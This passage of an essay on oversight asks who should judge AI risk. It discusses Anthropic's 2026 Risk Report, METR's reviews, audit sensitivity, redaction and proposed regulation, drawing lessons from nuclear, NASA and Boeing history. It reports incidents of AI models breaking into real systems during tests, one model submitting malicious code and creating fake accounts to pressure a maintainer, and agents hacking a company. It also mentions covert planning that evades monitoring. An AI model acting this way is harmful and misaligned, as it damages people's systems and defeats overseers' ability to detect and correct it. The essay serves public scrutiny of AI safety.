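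A lead who could change anything would also combine collection and judgment again. The person or agent in charge of a threat pipeline should be able to hold a report, order another search and demand an answer to an objection, but not edit the log, the source grades or the other judge's answer. When the decision is whether to use force, the lead should be a named officer whom a commander can question afterwards.

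### The Chinese ship again

In the case Lillis and Cohen revealed, a chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo, and officials found the error only after aircraft had taken off. Suppose the analyst had instead used a pipeline with these safeguards.

The log would have held the manifest, the intercepts and the public documents. A grader would have noted who wrote the manifest and whether the intercepts came from the same company. A second collector would have looked for ordinary uses of the cargo, and a model from another developer would have judged the evidence without seeing the first answer. Before the report went out, a program would have checked its citations and a named officer would have had to approve it.

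Where the error would have stopped depends on what kind of mistake it was, which the published accounts don't establish.

| Possible mistake | Where it would probably stop | How it could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot used records about another ship | A comparison of the ships' permanent registration numbers in the log | The records have no number, or somebody falsified it |
| It misread an entry in the manifest | The second judge | Both models misunderstand the same trade term |
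| It produced a detail found in none of its material | The citation check | The detail appears as an inference from genuine passages |

An invented detail is the easiest error to catch, because a program can search the log for it. A misread entry is the hardest, because models from different developers often share gaps in their knowledge. The officer in charge could send an unfamiliar term to a specialist in cargo documents, but only if somebody noticed it was unfamiliar.

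The analyst's second use of AI, formatting the findings as a standard report, would have been less dangerous. The formatting program would have had to keep the marks on each claim, and the military network would have rejected a report without them. But an analyst in a hurry could still have asked an ordinary chatbot and phoned a commander with the answer. The pipeline's design can't prevent that, so commanders would also have to refuse to act on unlogged reports.

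There was probably time for the checks, since the first five designs might have taken a few hours and a freighter at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day. Confirmation by a different sensor would have been harder. Photographs might show the size and number of crates, but many parts for a nuclear programme are not radioactive and look like ordinary machinery. If the ship was not due in a friendly port, the only physical check may have been to board it. A commander could then have received a well-sourced but low-confidence report and still sent the boarding party, though with a better reason to ask the captain for an inspection first.

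## Who should judge the dangers of AI systems themselves?

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually test them for dangers, interpret the results and decide whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. They also want to sell those models, so their position is closer to that of Richard Bissell, who judged his own plan for a landing in Cuba, than to that of the Aman officers who misread Egypt.

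Developers assess their own models for practical reasons. They have the models months before anyone else, and for a long time few outsiders knew how to test them, so if the company didn't assess a model, often nobody did.

### One company's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as they stood in mid-July. Its 186 pages cover chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and misalignment. A model is misaligned, roughly, if something in its workings could influence its behaviour in a way that a fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

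| Role | Who performed it for misalignment | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anthropic | Tested the models and monitored their use inside the company |
| Analysis | Anthropic | Turned the results into eight claims about the models and safeguards |
| Assessment | Anthropic | Rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February |
| Review | Claude, Anthropic's own model, and later an outside group | Commented on the finished argument |

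Anthropic also sets the thresholds at which a danger calls for stronger precautions, and it had changed two of them since February. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review. It had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the document.

To estimate the danger from misalignment, Anthropic divides it into kinds and multiplies three quantities for each:

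chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

As Mowshowitz points out, the formula is true by definition, but nobody can measure the quantities directly. Anthropic supports its estimates with the eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning harm without leaving signs of it in their written reasoning. Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. An error in the first claim could therefore defeat most of these seemingly separate barriers against disaster at once, much as one informant's lies strengthened two supposedly separate judgments about Iraq.

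### What the company had missed

The report discloses much that Anthropic could have kept quiet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the most serious example. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. An outsider who had read only Anthropic's description of its filters would probably not have discovered the gap.

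Another failure shows how outside review can help even before the reviewer reaches a conclusion. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have reached the internet by mistake, and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. The search used an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for the outside group, and that it contained a fourth case.

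Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known cases and nothing else as serious. This search was much wider, but Anthropic still chose what to search. The reviewing model also came from the same family as the models under investigation, so it may have missed misconduct that another developer's model would have detected.

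Anthropic also interpreted the incidents, telling Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The set-up was faulty, since Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a company facing new regulation had a strong interest in that being the whole explanation.

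### What METR could see

The outside group was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the first one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which appeared with an internal review by two other Anthropic researchers. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR said at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

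METR's review of the August 2026 report on misalignment, published on 20 October, had a narrower basis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

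Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. The reassurance from limited ability will weaken as models become more capable.

They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by that model "very low but not negligible", citing its own monitoring and audits for dangerous goals. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the audits were.

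Passing an audit is stronger evidence of safety when the audit is more sensitive, meaning that it catches a larger share of dangerous models. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that harmless models always pass. If the audit misses one dangerous model in twenty, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent. If it misses half of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 5 percent. A pass looks the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which audit the company ran without evidence of how often the audit catches models known to be dangerous.

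The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of the document, likewise found that specific weaknesses appear only in the unredacted text. There was a reasonable case for withholding the examples, because describing gaps in monitoring could help an attacker or a future model exploit them. But the omissions made the public version more reassuring than the full one, and the public had no way to correct for that.

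### A separate judge with the same evidence

In METR's October review, outsiders assessed the evidence, but Anthropic still collected it. The reviewers could find gaps in the argument and disagree with the rating, but they could not tell whether Anthropic had run the wrong tests or overlooked some transcripts unless the document contained a clue. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had the same difficulty in 2002, when it represented MI6's reports on Iraq mostly correctly but the reports were wrong.

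How badly this can mislead a judge depends on who selects the evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of failing each of ten independent tests. A judge who sees all ten results will see at least one failure 97 percent of the time, and one who sees three chosen at random will do so 66 percent of the time. If the developer shows the judge only the three best results, the judge sees a failure only when the model has failed at least eight tests, which happens less than 0.2 percent of the time. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic chooses its evidence this way, but a reviewer who has only the company's document can't rule it out. Even an honest developer can produce a milder version of this effect by reporting the tests it trusts.

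METR's earlier work on a different danger shows what independent collection adds. In February Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low, relying partly on a survey of staff who used them. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted it because its own tests had since found the model incapable of such work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

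On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to receive nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, adds that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public and private versions of the August report had differed on a closely related point. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly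 Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording is accurate for that figure, but it would leave most readers with the wrong impression.

Better access came with heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and state which important evidence it had to leave out. The public therefore has a more independent judge than before, but must take more of the judge's reasoning on trust.

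Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks that outsiders should do more than verify companies' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most such claims are too vague to verify, and that we lack concrete evidence about how AI might escape human control and what companies do to prevent it. Cotra wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then check whether an evaluator had been incompetent or too friendly to the company. This amounts to a call for separate collection. METR's calculation of the research speed-up suggests that even reanalyzing a company's existing figures can be useful.

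### Three earlier attempts to move the judge

Nuclear power, space flight and aviation faced the same problem, and each dealt with it differently.

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The division that developed new reactors also ran the safety research, so the regulators depended for evidence on colleagues who were promoting the technology. At public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories expressed doubts about whether emergency cooling would work. In 1974, Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and reactor development to another agency, now part of the Department of Energy. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office, so the new regulator took over some of the evidence collection as well as the final judgment.

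Many of the same people stayed on as regulators. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. A valve had failed in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but other operators had not received an effective warning.

Davis-Besse later showed the other weakness, that the NRC depended on the operator for facts. In 2001 the NRC wanted plants of its type to inspect for cracks by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense. In 2006 the company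 admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

No American commercial reactor has had an accident as serious as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 since then. The split may deserve some of the credit, but so may the operators, who after the accident set up their own body to inspect one another's plants.

NASA's problem was closer to Israel's in 1973. When the space shuttle *Columbia* took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. Engineers asked for military photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers had already decided that foam was not a danger to the flight. They did not pursue the requests, and cancelled one. *Columbia* broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

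The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) proposed an independent technical authority. Headquarters would fund it directly, it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and it alone could waive technical requirements or decide what counted as an abnormal event. NASA gave these powers to its chief engineer, who delegated them to specialists, but within about two years NASA had replaced this arrangement with a looser one that relied more on its field centres. At a review in June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching *Discovery* because of the remaining foam problem. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station, and *Discovery* flew safely in July.

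The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* without losing a crew. The dissent in 2006 at least reached the decision-maker, unlike the engineers' worries in 2003. But NASA also improved collection by adding cameras at launch and inspecting the heat shield in orbit, and these changes may have protected later crews more than the new authority did.

In aviation, by contrast, manufacturers gained more control over who judges their designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers approve designs on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these engineers and they reported to it. From 2005, it let companies such as Boeing choose and manage them.

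While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Late in the process, it made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge it properly. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 percent of the employees acting for the FAA who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

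A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve these employees individually and banned interference with them. The FAA also took back the final safety check on each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel still blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. A better design review would not have prevented this manufacturing fault. The FAA began returning some of the final checks to Boeing in September 2025.

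All three overseers needed facts that somebody else controlled. The NRC was legally independent but was still misled about the inside of a reactor. Boeing's representatives knew the aircraft well but depended on Boeing for their careers. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have some of the advantages of both, since they work inside the company but for a different employer, though unlike the NRC they have no power to stop anything.

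### Current rules and proposals

American state laws mostly require developers to disclose how they handle safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). An Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

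Members of Congress have proposed moving the final judgment to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Amodei's plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), combines compulsory risk assessments and outside testing with evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training.

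| Rule or proposal | Who collects and analyses | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, which must publish its framework |
| Illinois's law, from 2028 | The developer, with an annual independent audit | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | The developer and a federal regulator | The regulator can block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
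| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | The developer and a federal regulator | The regulator, which must approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer and government evaluators inside it | The regulator can block a model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's plan | The developer, outside testers and evaluators inside it | The developer, unless the government blocks training |

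How useful the Illinois audits are could depend on what the auditors are allowed to do. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own framework will pass a company that carefully follows a poor one. If auditors can also run new tests and choose which records to read, they would be a second collector of evidence. Timing also matters, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose a step in the six months between its two reports.

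Government AI institutes already collect some evidence themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models that developers agree to share, but they can't stop a release. In a British test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that no harm resulted. The test gave the institute evidence that the developer did not have. But the institute ran it with internet access on, which shows that outside collectors can cause the kind of incident they are looking for.

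### Who is qualified, and who pays?

Few people understand AI models well enough to judge them, and most of those who do work for the developers. The FAA gave a similar reason for delegating certification work to aircraft manufacturers. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is tiny by comparison. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff and partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

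The shortage is a reason to have outsiders work on the questions where independence matters most, such as how often a company's audits catch a model with a planted fault, instead of repeating every test. Outsiders can also compare companies, which no developer can do alone. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its redactions also did less damage than those in November, since METR states that none removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

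If companies hire and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required pollution audits. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

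The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. It also concerned smoke and waste water, which a second inspector can remeasure. Loss of control over an AI model is much harder to measure. But the experiment's rules would be easy to copy in Illinois, where the state could collect a fee from each developer and choose the auditor itself.

METR reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not depend on one client's fees. Gyges is more concerned about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social connections with employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's people. That is a fair objection to calling METR a regulator. Still, in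 each of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR found the evidence or the thresholds inadequate, though it agreed that the risk was low. An overly friendly reviewer might have reached the same verdicts, and so might a strict one if the models were not yet dangerous.

### Secrecy and capture

Developers have a serious reason for secrecy when the evidence concerns how to build more powerful AI. Publishing a method that doubles the speed of research could lead every competitor to adopt it, which would increase the danger the evaluators are studying. Cotra accepts that some redaction is necessary. For example, METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face described its methods but left out the exact instructions it gave its own AI tools. A second evaluator, perhaps from a government institute, could see the secret evidence and write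 its own judgment before reading METR's. This would check METR's interpretation without revealing the evidence to competitors, though the public would still have to trust both evaluators.

A regulator may also come to serve the industry it regulates. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*), a term that also covers rules that large companies support because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Some advocates of strict regulation also distrust Anthropic. Mowshowitz was not sure that a draft bill leaked from the company was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei replies that Anthropic supported California's law when doing so was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version.

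Evaluators who work inside a company for years may grow loyal to it, as Davies's old spy-handlers did to their agents. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators station in large banks. The NRC similarly bases inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and normally limits them to seven years at one site. Seven years is too long for a field that changes as quickly as AI, but a shorter rotation would have few drawbacks. It would also spread knowledge of each company's methods among the evaluators, though the companies may dislike that.
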